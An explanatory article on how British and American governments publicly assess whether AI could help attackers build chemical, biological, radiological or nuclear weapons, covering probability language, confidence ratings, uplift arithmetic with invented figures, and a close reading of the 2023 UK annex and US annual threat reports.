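# Published government assessments of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction risk

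## How secret intelligence becomes a public judgement about AI and weapons

Governments sometimes publish judgements on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Officials call these "CBRN weapons", and they are what "weapons of mass destruction" usually means. Chemical weapons poison their victims, biological weapons use germs or toxins, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atoms. The main published judgements about AI come from Britain and the United States. Some rest partly on secret intelligence, so the public can read the conclusions but not all the evidence. The judgements also use ordinary-sounding phrases, such as "realistic possibility" and "low confidence", that have official definitions.

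### Who writes a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a government body's written judgement about who may cause harm, by what means and how likely that is. The UK government's October 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", so a laboratory accident is a risk but not a threat. Anyone assessing a threat has to judge what people want and what they are able to do.

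The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) is Britain's central body for this work and serves the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policy makers. The UK government also makes it responsible for early warning. The JIO compares its work to a jigsaw, in which analysts find the pieces and fit them together, while an assessment describes the whole picture "even when some of the jigsaw pieces are missing". It uses "all-source" material, from secret reports to newspapers, academics and private companies. This range matters for AI because developers and scientists outside government have much of the expertise. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials whose chair also heads the JIO, reviews and endorses the assessments.

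The best-known assessment in the United States is the annual report on worldwide threats to the country. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to produce it. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Director's office (ODNI), prepares the text with the agencies. In the latest edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrated on the most direct and serious threats, "primarily during the next year", and used information available up to 14 March 2026. A one-year focus is awkward for a fast-moving technology, because a danger that analysts expect in three years may get little or no space even if no one has judged it to be small.

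### From the secret version to the public one

Under the U.S. Code, the Director must submit the annual report in unclassified form and may add a classified annex "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods". Committees of Congress can then question the Director in an open hearing, followed immediately by a closed one for whatever the Director could not discuss in public. The foreword to the 2026 edition also includes an offer to give policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

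Officials sometimes produce a public assessment by cutting down a secret one. The fullest official account of this process concerns a different subject, Russian interference in the 2016 American election. ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) explains that the public report's conclusions all appeared in the classified report, but that the public report "does not and cannot include the full supporting information". Apart from those cuts, officials made only minor edits for readability. If an agency keeps to that practice, outsiders can trust that a published conclusion matches the classified one, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the conclusion is well founded.

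The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the "external version" of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, but that description doesn't specify how far the two differ. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), which sets common standards for Britain's more than 1,700 intelligence analysts, tells them to keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment, with notes on the main evidence behind every judgement and any contradictory evidence that affects it. This copy is kept for audit, and a published assessment need not include the notes.

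### What the probability words mean

Intelligence analysts rarely have statistics from which to calculate a probability. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives this as the office's reason for preferring words to figures, since a reader who saw "55%" would think the judgement more precise than it is. But people may use "likely" and "possible" for the same probability, so British analysts use a probability yardstick, a fixed scale that ties each term to a range of percentages. The UK assessment of October 2023 uses it, and Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, has explained it to the public alongside its published updates on the war in Ukraine.

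The American equivalent is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 directive. The failures over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 did much to shape the standards. ODNI allows two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
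| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

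The British figures are approximate, and the scale has gaps that appear deliberate, with no term for 22% or 52%. The American ranges are continuous. The more important difference for anyone comparing documents is that the two countries use different words for the same odds. British analysts would call a 42% chance a "realistic possibility", while American analysts would call it "unlikely". Although the number is the same, the British term sounds like a warning and the American one sounds reassuring.

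Neither scale includes words such as "could", "may" and "might", which mean little more than that something is possible. PHIA warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but commit the writer to nothing. These verbs are common in writing about AI, and a reader should not take them to mean "likely".

### Confidence is a separate scale

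A probability term describes how likely an event is, while analytic confidence describes how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never heard of either player in a tennis match may also put the chances at 50%, but with low confidence, because news of an injury would change the estimate.

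British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. PHIA asks them to consider the information they hold, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. For AI, the last criterion could lower a rating even when evidence is plentiful, because evidence about last year's models may be a poor guide to next year's. A written statement accompanies the rating and explains the sources of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. ODNI similarly describes confidence as depending on the logic and evidence behind a judgement and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

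The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows that an agency can judge one explanation more likely than another while having low confidence in that judgement. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which used information up to August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged natural exposure to an infected animal to be the most likely origin, with low confidence. One agency judged a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. In January 2025, the CIA released a finding that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one (Fortune, 2025). It also held this view with low confidence, and did not base it on new intelligence. Repeating the finding without its confidence level would make it sound much firmer than the CIA did.

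To avoid confusing confidence with likelihood, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2021 assessment breaks this rule in its opening summary, where agencies "assess with low confidence" that an origin was "most likely" natural. The two scales are still partly related, because an analyst with a few contradictory reports can hardly call anything almost certain.

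### Uplift, and the steps between an idea and an attack

Assessments of AI try to judge uplift, which is the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause harm with AI, compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats a page from a public textbook gives little uplift to someone who could have found the book. The size of the effect also depends on the user. Trained scientists in a state weapons programme may gain nothing from an explanation that saves a beginner months of reading. The claim that "AI provides uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the user is and what they could do without AI. Many assessments concentrate on non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal organisations or individuals who do not act for a government.

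An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. Production in particular requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

A chatbot can most plausibly help with planning, which consists largely of finding, sorting and understanding information. The UK government judged in 2023 that generative AI can "assemble knowledge on physical attacks", but that the need for components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge would remain a barrier. A chatbot can give advice about materials or delivery, but it cannot supply the materials or deliver a weapon. Its effect on tacit knowledge is harder to judge. Text cannot supply a skill that comes only from practice, but beginners also learn from experienced colleagues who tell them what went wrong, and a model that answers questions after each failure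 might do part of that job. Software that places orders or runs laboratory equipment would help with more than advice, so it matters which kind of system the assessors had in mind.

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose an attack needs four steps, with tacit knowledge counted as part of production. Each number is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are done, so the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the four.

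| Invented case | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |
| AI helps with planning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0018 |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| AI helps with planning and production | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0036 |

Without AI, six attempts in ten thousand succeed. When AI raises the chance of adequate planning from 0.2 to 0.6, the figure triples to eighteen in ten thousand, and more than 99.8% of attempts still fail. One official can therefore truthfully write that AI lowers barriers to an attack while another, describing the same situation, truthfully writes that the barriers persist.

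The third row shows that even flawless help with planning cannot raise the total above 0.003, because the other steps stay as hard as before. In the fourth row, a modest improvement in production, on top of the help with planning, raises the total to six times its starting value, which is why the argument about tacit knowledge matters so much.

Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on the chance that each attempt succeeds. Ten attempts a year, each with a 0.0006 chance of success, give 0.006 expected successes a year. If AI tripled that chance and encouraged fifty people to try instead of ten, the figure would be 0.09, fifteen times as high. If each success killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 60 a year to 900, although in most years no attack would succeed.

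The British and American probability scales are too coarse to distinguish a 0.06% chance from a 0.18% chance. Both are a "remote chance" on the British scale, and both fall below 1%, where the American scale begins. The statement "AI will make planning easier" might, however, be almost certain. A probability term therefore means little until the reader knows whether it refers to AI lowering a barrier, someone trying to exploit this, or an attack succeeding.

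### Why governments withhold the evidence

Governments have two main reasons to withhold the evidence. One is to protect sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts and techniques that produce intelligence. ODNI argued in 2017 that exposing them would "imperil the ability to collect critical foreign intelligence in the future". For example, if an informant reports that a terrorist group has been asking a chatbot about weapons and the government publishes the questions, the group may work out who talked.

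The other reason for secrecy, which applies even where no spy is involved, is that a finding may be an information hazard, meaning a true statement that could help someone cause harm if published. Suppose government testers find that a particular model gives correct help at a point where amateurs usually fail. That result would be excellent evidence of uplift, but an attacker could also learn from it which model to use and what to ask. The American provision on annual threat reports mentions only sources and methods as grounds for a classified annex. But an information hazard can last longer than the need to protect an informant, because a dangerous technique stays dangerous for as long as it works.

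Both reasons are respectable, but they leave the public unable to tell whether a government is withholding evidence or never had any. The best clue available is the confidence rating, which describes the quality of the material readers will not see. Readers can also compare successive editions of an assessment. PHIA and ODNI both tell analysts to state where a major judgement has changed, so an unexplained change in wording is a reason to ask questions.

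## The UK assessment of October 2023

In October 2023 the UK government published a six-page assessment of how generative AI (AI that creates text, images and other content) might affect public safety up to 2025. It was an annex to the government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a longer discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. Only a handful of sentences in the assessment concern weapons, and the government claims much less in them than a quick reading suggests.

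### Who issued it, and on what basis

The document carries no agency's name. The web page for the whole package gives a contact address at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a footnote in the discussion paper lists "HM government" as the author.

Accounts of the assessment's origin differ. Rishi Sunak called it "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities" in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The UK government's press release for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described it more modestly as "a report drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". The BBC reported in *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* that it was based in part on "declassified information from intelligence agencies". In the assessment itself, the UK government listed its sources as "existing and novel research,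 intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source".

Judging by its source list, the UK document is more likely a report by officials who had read intelligence assessments than an assessment by intelligence agencies. However, it uses the probability yardstick and the phrase "we assess", which suggests that trained analysts were involved. No individual claim has a source attached, so a reader can't tell whether the weapons passages rest on a secret report, a journal article or a conversation with a chemist.

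The officials left out military uses of generative AI, and the item on weapons deals only with "non-state violent actors", so the document does not assess whether AI might help a state's weapons programme. They also looked no further than 2025, because the technology was moving fast and experts did not agree on how to measure it. The exact end date is unclear because most forecasts run "to 2025" or "by 2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year, while one passage covers "the next 18 months", a period that ended in April 2025.

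### What the weapons passages commit the government to

The firmest warning is in paragraph 5, where the UK government judged that generative AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers. That paragraph covers organised groups, political activists and lone actors, but doesn't mention weapons. The next paragraph is about criminals who use AI for scams, ransomware and voice cloning. The judgement would be true even if AI only helped fraudsters write fluent emails in a foreign language.

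The summary at the front contains a stronger claim, that AI "will almost certainly enable less-sophisticated threat actors to conduct previously unattainable attacks". Lower barriers make an attack easier to attempt, but this claim is that such actors will carry one out. Both versions use "almost certainly", the strongest probability term on the British scale, and the officials did not explain the difference.

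Paragraph 7 states that generative AI "has the potential" to help terrorists with six activities, including weapons development and attack planning, but this phrase is not on the probability yardstick. The next sentence does use a yardstick term, stating that "dependence on physical supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment" to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the assessment does not indicate how large the impediment is or make the same judgement about tacit knowledge.

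The assessment names chemical, biological and radiological weapons only once, in a paragraph 10 item headed "Weapon instruction", which says generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" on attacks with them. It adds that leading companies were building safeguards, but that these varied in effectiveness. According to the assessment, other barriers, including tacit knowledge, "will persist", though "these barriers have been falling and generative AI could accelerate this trend".

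The item's claim about what chatbots "can" do was already true of public libraries. The item includes no comparison with a search engine, so readers cannot judge how much uplift chatbots provide.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The officials wrote "including", so they didn't formally exclude them, and they gave no reason for the omission. A plausible explanation is that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting scarce, closely guarded material, so better access to information matters less, but this is a guess. The assessment did not find that AI poses no nuclear risk.

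| Passage | Judgement | Probability term |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 5 | AI lowers barriers for less sophisticated attackers in general | Almost certainly |
| Paragraph 7 | AI improves terrorists' weapons development and attack planning | None ("has the potential") |
| Paragraph 7 | Supply chains still impede sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly |
| Paragraph 10 | AI helps non-state attackers assemble knowledge, including on chemical, biological and radiological weapons | None ("can") |
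| Paragraph 10 | Other barriers persist | None ("will") |
| Paragraph 10 | AI makes those barriers fall faster | None ("could") |
| Nowhere | Someone attempts or completes a CBRN attack with AI's help | No judgement |

The assessment therefore gives firm probabilities for general access and for the remaining obstacle, but not for a CBRN attack. A reader could accept all of it whether they expected an AI-assisted attack within two years or thought that almost impossible.

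Some of this care was lost in public accounts of the reports. Sunak said at the Royal Society that they were a "stark warning" and that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He kept the "could", but he changed "assemble knowledge" to "build" and did not mention supply chains. The BBC was more faithful on this point, quoting the weapons item and then covering the obstacles. But it reported that by 2025 AI was "likely" to help create faster and more effective cyber-attacks, where the official wording is only "can be used to". CIR Magazine, a trade publication, added the same "likely" in *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. Because the official document uses a probability yardstick, the added word turns a statement of possibility into a forecast with better than even odds.

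### Where weapons stand among the other risks

The officials ranked digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, as both the most likely and the most damaging up to 2025. They expected risks to political systems and societies, such as manipulation by fake media, to become just as significant over the period. They wrote that physical risks would "likely rise" because companies would build AI into infrastructure and other physical systems, where it might fail or come under attack, so this forecast does not cover CBRN weapons either.

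In its conclusions, the UK government saw a "realistic possibility" that generative AI would speed up "some of the technologies it converges with", and listed biotechnologies, quantum computing, novel materials and telecommunications. The judgement would hold even if AI sped up only one of the four. Any resulting increase in risk would "likely be felt beyond 2025".

The low ranking of physical risks up to 2025 is no evidence that they would rank low in 2027. Many biosecurity specialists worry less about a chatbot that explains known biology than about AI that advances the science itself, and the officials' own timetable put most of that danger outside the period they were assessing.

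### What a reader cannot check

The officials named no terrorist group and described no plot or arrest. They reported no test in which anyone asked a model about weapons. They did not state their analytic confidence in any judgement or include any footnotes.

The document contains some data, in three charts. The first shows how quickly apps reached 100 million users (ChatGPT took two months), the second counts the universities and companies behind notable AI systems, and the third shows how much computing power developers used for training. These charts describe the AI industry and provide no evidence about whether a terrorist could make a weapon.

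The need to protect sources can explain some of the gaps, such as the absence of named groups, but not all of them. The officials also wrote that AI tools had "already been shown capable of persuading humans on political issues" without naming the research, and citing published research would have endangered nobody. They may simply have followed the usual style of short briefings, which leave out references.

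The assessment comes closest to a confidence statement in its conclusions, where officials wrote that governments would "highly likely not have full insight into private sector progress" and would find it hard to monitor which dangerous people were adopting AI. The officials also expected "significant potential for technological surprise". These caveats are good reasons to treat the weapons judgements as tentative, but they apply to the whole document and do not show which judgements were weak.

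### The companion discussion paper

The discussion paper covers some of the same topics and has 279 notes, most of which cite open research. It is not official policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner known for work on neural networks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI.

The UK government was more open about its doubts on biological and chemical weapons here than in the assessment. Experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Models could give tailored scientific advice and had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". However, the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", and significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained. Advances in AI and laboratory automation might lower some of these barriers in the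 near future. It was unclear whether AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this".

That caveat weakens much of the evidence available in 2023. The discussion paper cites a study by Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. According to *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), the chatbots suggested candidate pathogens and offered practical guidance. A similar group with only a search engine might have done as well, so the study can't show how much the chatbots added.

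The references also provide less support than their number suggests. The section on biological and chemical risks has sixteen notes, but six of them cite the same report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The discussion paper relies on this report for claims including the disagreement among experts and the remaining laboratory barriers. The report was still "forthcoming" when the discussion paper appeared, so readers could not look it up.

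The paper's firmest statement about misuse is that AI will "almost certainly" lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers. Its only reference for this is the assessment, which has no footnotes. The two papers therefore do not count as independent support for the claim.

A better comparison is a report published in December by Janjeva and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They drew on published research and interviews with more than 50 experts. Under the same heading, "Weapon instruction", they argued that generative AI would be of limited use to low-skill attackers in this field, who may not know what to ask and can't easily tell a correct answer from a false one. Even with correct answers, these attackers would face highly specialised, hands-on work. By contrast, a chatbot can produce a finished scam email, leaving a fraudster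 little to do except send it.

Janjeva and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, so readers can't check some of their evidence either. But their notes show whether a claim came from a government official, an academic or a published paper, which the assessment does not. Their argument also helps to explain how the government could be almost certain about barriers in general but so guarded about weapons, since the low-skill attackers AI helps most are mainly those whose crimes need no laboratory.

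*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the third paper in the package, came from the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. It also describes its method, which combined desk research and consultations with over 50 experts between April and September 2023. So the assessment's lack of references was not a rule for the whole package.

### How the forecasts turned out

Now that 2025 is over, several forecasts can be checked. The end of the year is the fairest deadline because it is the stricter one for predictions that something would not happen.

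The officials thought technical progress was "unlikely" to slow, and it sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its general capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

They also judged that open-source models would "almost certainly improve" but were "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025". Both forecasts held. The relevant models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and estimates of their lag vary with the test:

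- AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to eight months in December 2025.
- Epoch AI had put the average at three months that October.
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, has a lag of roughly 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones.

None of these estimates has open models ahead of the best commercial ones. But the forecast was less comforting than it may have sounded, because the commercial models were improving too. Even with a lag of ten months, the open models of late 2025 were about as good as the best commercial models of early 2025, which were far better than anything available when the officials were writing. Open models matter for weapons risk because users can remove their safety features fairly cheaply, as the UK government noted in the discussion paper.

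The officials assessed that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". In AISI's tests, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% in late 2025. The institute also first tested a model that could finish expert-level tasks in 2025. On a strict reading the forecast was right, because models still failed half the apprentice tasks. But the officials never defined "fully automate". If a single break-in without human help would count, the standard is much lower, and these scores don't show whether a model had met it.

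The forecast was also soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned of a transformation in cyber-attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted by the campaign group CARE in *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026).

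| Forecast in 2023 | Term | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress slows | Unlikely | It sped up |
| Open-source models improve | Almost certain | They did |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | They stayed months behind |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | It had not, on a strict reading |
| AI speeds up some converging technologies | Realistic possibility | One outcome can't test a near-even forecast |
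| AI lowers barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certain | Plausible for cybercrime, unmeasured for CBRN weapons |
| Supply chains impede sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | No public measure to test it against |

This is a good record on the questions that have answers, but a few correct forecasts are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of open models overtaking commercial ones at 15%, and a more worried colleague had put it at 40%. The first would have given the actual outcome, that they did not overtake, an 85% chance, and the second 60%. The result therefore favours the first analyst by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.85 to 0.60).

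The successful predictions are also all about AI technology, where companies release products that outsiders can test. Skill at predicting what models will do doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting what terrorists will do with them, and the officials made almost no predictions about terrorists' use of AI that can be checked.

### Why two quiet years prove little

No AI-enabled CBRN attack was publicly known by the end of 2025. That absence does not support the assessment or show that the danger was exaggerated.

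The assessment did not forecast an attack, so the absence of one is not evidence for or against it. An attack would not have disproved it either, because it stated only that supply chains would remain an impediment, which a determined group can sometimes overcome.

The absence is weak evidence about the danger itself because successful CBRN attacks are rare with or without AI. **The rates in this example are invented.** Suppose that without AI the world would see one successful attack every 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year, and that AI might have tripled the rate to 0.15. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × years). Over two years that gives:

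- without any effect from AI, e^(−0.1), or about 90%
- with the rate tripled, e^(−0.3), or about 74%

Two years without an attack is the most probable outcome in both cases. Someone who began with even odds between "no effect" and "tripled" should now favour "no effect" by 0.90 to 0.74, a probability of 55%. Reaching 95% this way would take about 29 years without an attack, and the calculation unrealistically assumes that AI would not change in that time.

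Public information is also incomplete. Police may stop a plot and keep the details secret, and a failed attempt may never come to light. Even after an attack, investigators might not learn that the attacker had used a chatbot. A House of Lords committee raised a related problem in 2024. *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, the UK Parliament's summary of the committee's findings, says that catastrophic risks, including biological attacks that kill thousands, are "less likely" than nearer-term harms but impossible to rule out, and that there are "no early warning indicators" for them.

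Experiments would provide better evidence than attacks, because researchers could run them many times in the two years covered by the forecast. Researchers can give one group of beginners a chatbot and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task. This would supply the comparison that the discussion paper found missing in 2023.

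## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessments, 2016 to 2026

US intelligence chiefs gave Congress a public list of threats each year even before Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, enacted in December 2020, required one. In 2016 the list was still the testimony of the Director of National Intelligence, who called it "my statement".

Analysts used information up to 22 January for the 2024 edition. ODNI (2024) published the report on 11 March, and the House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on it the next day, seven weeks after the information cutoff.

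Each annual threat assessment covers the whole world in 30 or 40 pages, so it has room for only a few sentences on AI and weapons. Readers tend to draw conclusions from where such sentences appear as well as from their wording. An early example of this involved a technology other than AI.

### The 2016 listing of genome editing

In February 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, ended the weapons chapter of his testimony with a paragraph on genome editing, a set of techniques for altering the DNA inside living cells. The chapter also covered North Korea's nuclear tests, chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq, and Iran's nuclear programme. According to ABC7 News, a local television station, genome editing had never been listed alongside such threats before.

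Clapper (2016), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, wrote that research in countries with "different regulatory or ethical standards" from Western ones "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents or products. "Probably" (55–80%) is the likelihood that the risk increases, and the risk could still be small. More alarmingly, he wrote that misuse "might lead to far-reaching economic and national security implications", but "might" is not on the probability scale. He named no country, laboratory or group. He added the caveat that researchers would probably still struggle to get the changes they wanted because the available tools had technical limits.

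He offered very little evidence. One page earlier, on chemical attacks by non-state groups, he had cited an investigation by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. On genome editing, he mentioned only that prominent American and European biologists had questioned unregulated changes to human reproductive cells. That dispute was about inherited changes in people, not whether anyone was trying to make a weapon.

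Press reports went further than Clapper had. *Top U.S. Intelligence Official Calls Gene Editing a WMD Threat* (Regalado, 2016) opened with "Genome editing is a weapon of mass destruction" and attributed the view to Clapper. He had placed genome editing under the heading "Weapons of Mass Destruction and Proliferation" but had called it a "dual-use technology", meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. ABC7 News told viewers that officials feared terrorists would use the technique to find a new way to attack, although the assessment's paragraph on genome editing does not mention terrorists.

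Some commentators thought the warning was reasonable. One, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *US Government warns gene editing could be used as weapon* (2016), wrote that Clapper "has a point". In the Atlantic Council's *Gene Editing*, Mathew Burrows, who worked on strategic foresight there, called for planning that took the threat into account. Clapper's own reasons for concern were public facts: the technology was cheap, widely available and improving fast. Neither commentator needed secret intelligence to agree with him, so their agreement doesn't show that the agencies knew anything more.

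Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, described the 2016 assessment as an unclassified summary of a much longer classified document, and as Clapper's chance to set priorities and "prepare Congress for budget requests" (Schneier, 2016, *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*). If he was right, a new technology on the list may reflect what the agencies want Congress to pay for as well as what they have found.

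The same testimony has a paragraph on AI in a separate chapter on cyber and technology. Clapper listed "advances in foreign weapon and intelligence systems" among the possible results of wider AI use, along with accidents and unemployment. The paragraph on genome editing does not contain the word "weapon". Genome editing made headlines as a weapon of mass destruction because it appeared in the chapter on those weapons, even though Clapper warned at the start that the order of topics did "not necessarily indicate" their importance.

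The following year's edition had separate headings for "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies" and weapons of mass destruction, according to the contents list in *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence* (Erickson, 2017).

### Biotechnology among the weapons, AI among the technologies

By 2023, ODNI was discussing AI and biotechnology in the same passage. It wrote in that year's assessment that both were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes", and that converging technologies could lead to "asymmetric threats", which let a weaker opponent hurt a stronger one. That description would cover a biological weapon designed with AI, but it would also cover a drone. When ODNI reused the phrase in 2024, its example was "advanced UAVs".

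In a passage on biological weapons in the health chapter, ODNI wrote that rapid advances in "bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing" could enable "novel biological weapons" that are harder to detect, trace and treat. The list does not include AI. The closest item is bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data.

Analysts repeated those four technologies, in the same order, in 2024 and 2026. Genome editing is thus still listed among the weapons ten years after Clapper put it there, and AI has not been added. In the same sentence, the "novel biological weapons" of 2023 became the vaguer "novel biological threats" in 2024, and in 2026 analysts added the possibility of accidents that release germs. The later editions contain no explanation for the change from "weapons" to "threats".

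All three versions use "could" without giving a probability. They also lack Clapper's caveat about technical limits. British officials had named tacit knowledge as a remaining barrier in October 2023, but these American passages mention no such barrier.

| Edition | AI and weapons | AI or dual-use biotechnology in the passages on weapons of mass destruction | Who has or might seek CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
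| 2016 | "Advances in foreign weapon and intelligence systems" | Genome editing | States, and non-state groups in Syria and Iraq |
| 2023 | "Asymmetric threats", with no weapon named | Biotechnology, but not AI | States |
| 2024 | "New chemical weapons" | Biotechnology, but not AI | States, other non-state actors and terrorists |
| 2025 | "Intelligent weapons" (China); battlefield uses (Russia) | Neither, in the passages on China and Russia | States |
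| 2026 | "Weapons and systems design" | Biotechnology, but not AI | States |

### The 2024 sentence on chemical weapons

The 2024 edition is the only one of the four from 2023 to 2026 that mentions AI together with a weapon of mass destruction. In a passage on disruptive technology, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that advances in AI would have "potentially huge economic impacts" and "unintended consequences". The examples ranged from deepfakes to "the development of AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons".

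The bullet points below this sentence are about China and Russia, but they cover other subjects, so the sentence is not an accusation against either country. The uses of AI listed for China include mass surveillance, healthcare, drug discovery and "intelligent weapons platforms", and the example for Russia is deepfakes. The analysts praised AI in drug discovery as a way to save time and money. They didn't mention a link to chemical weapons, though they may have had one in mind, since software that predicts how a compound behaves in the body could in principle interest someone looking for harmful compounds.

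The word "unintended" is also odd. People develop chemical weapons deliberately, so the consequences must be unintended by the people building AI. The sentence therefore describes a side effect of the AI industry, which isn't a threat under the British definition because that requires an actor with intent. The sentence also includes no estimate of how much AI would help, no comparison with what a chemist could do without it, and no probability term.

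Lack of space or format does not fully explain this. In the same edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community set out which agencies favoured which origin for COVID-19, and reported that most agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary had caused the unexplained illnesses known as anomalous health incidents. Analysts could have treated AI and chemical weapons the same way if they had reached an agreed judgement, or a clear disagreement, that they were free to publish.

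The AI remark also looks marginal beside the edition's passage on chemical weapons, two pages later. Analysts warned that the use of such weapons "could increase in the near future", particularly outside battles between states. Their examples were Syria's attacks on opposition groups and civilians, and targeted killings by North Korea and Russia. They expected that more governments might use chemicals against dissidents, protesters or refugees. The passage attributes the danger to governments' willingness to use existing weapons rather than to new inventions.

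### Terrorists appear once

The annual reports contain very little about terrorists and lone attackers, the subject of much of the public argument about AI and weapons. In 2024 the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that terrorists would "maintain an interest" in attacks with chemical, biological and radioactive materials. It added that extremists of various kinds were circulating "instructions of varied credibility" on social media and online forums.

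That second observation raises the question of uplift, since a chatbot might help a beginner tell good instructions from bad ones. The analysts did not address that question or mention AI in the passage.

The terrorism pages of the 2023, 2025 and 2026 assessments do not mention CBRN weapons. In 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that the most likely terrorist attacks in the United States were those by lone offenders based there, and found that teenage Islamist extremists accounted for a significant share of plots in 2025. Its examples included a 16-year-old who rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle and tried to stab an officer. Such attackers do not currently use sophisticated weapons, and the public 2026 report does not assess whether AI could change that.

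The 2025 edition covers threats by actor, starting with drug traffickers and other non-state groups, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This leaves less room for such questions, because there is no general chapter on weapons of mass destruction in which to discuss a technology that might help several kinds of attacker. Steptoe (2025), a law firm, called the edition "narrower in scope" than earlier reports.

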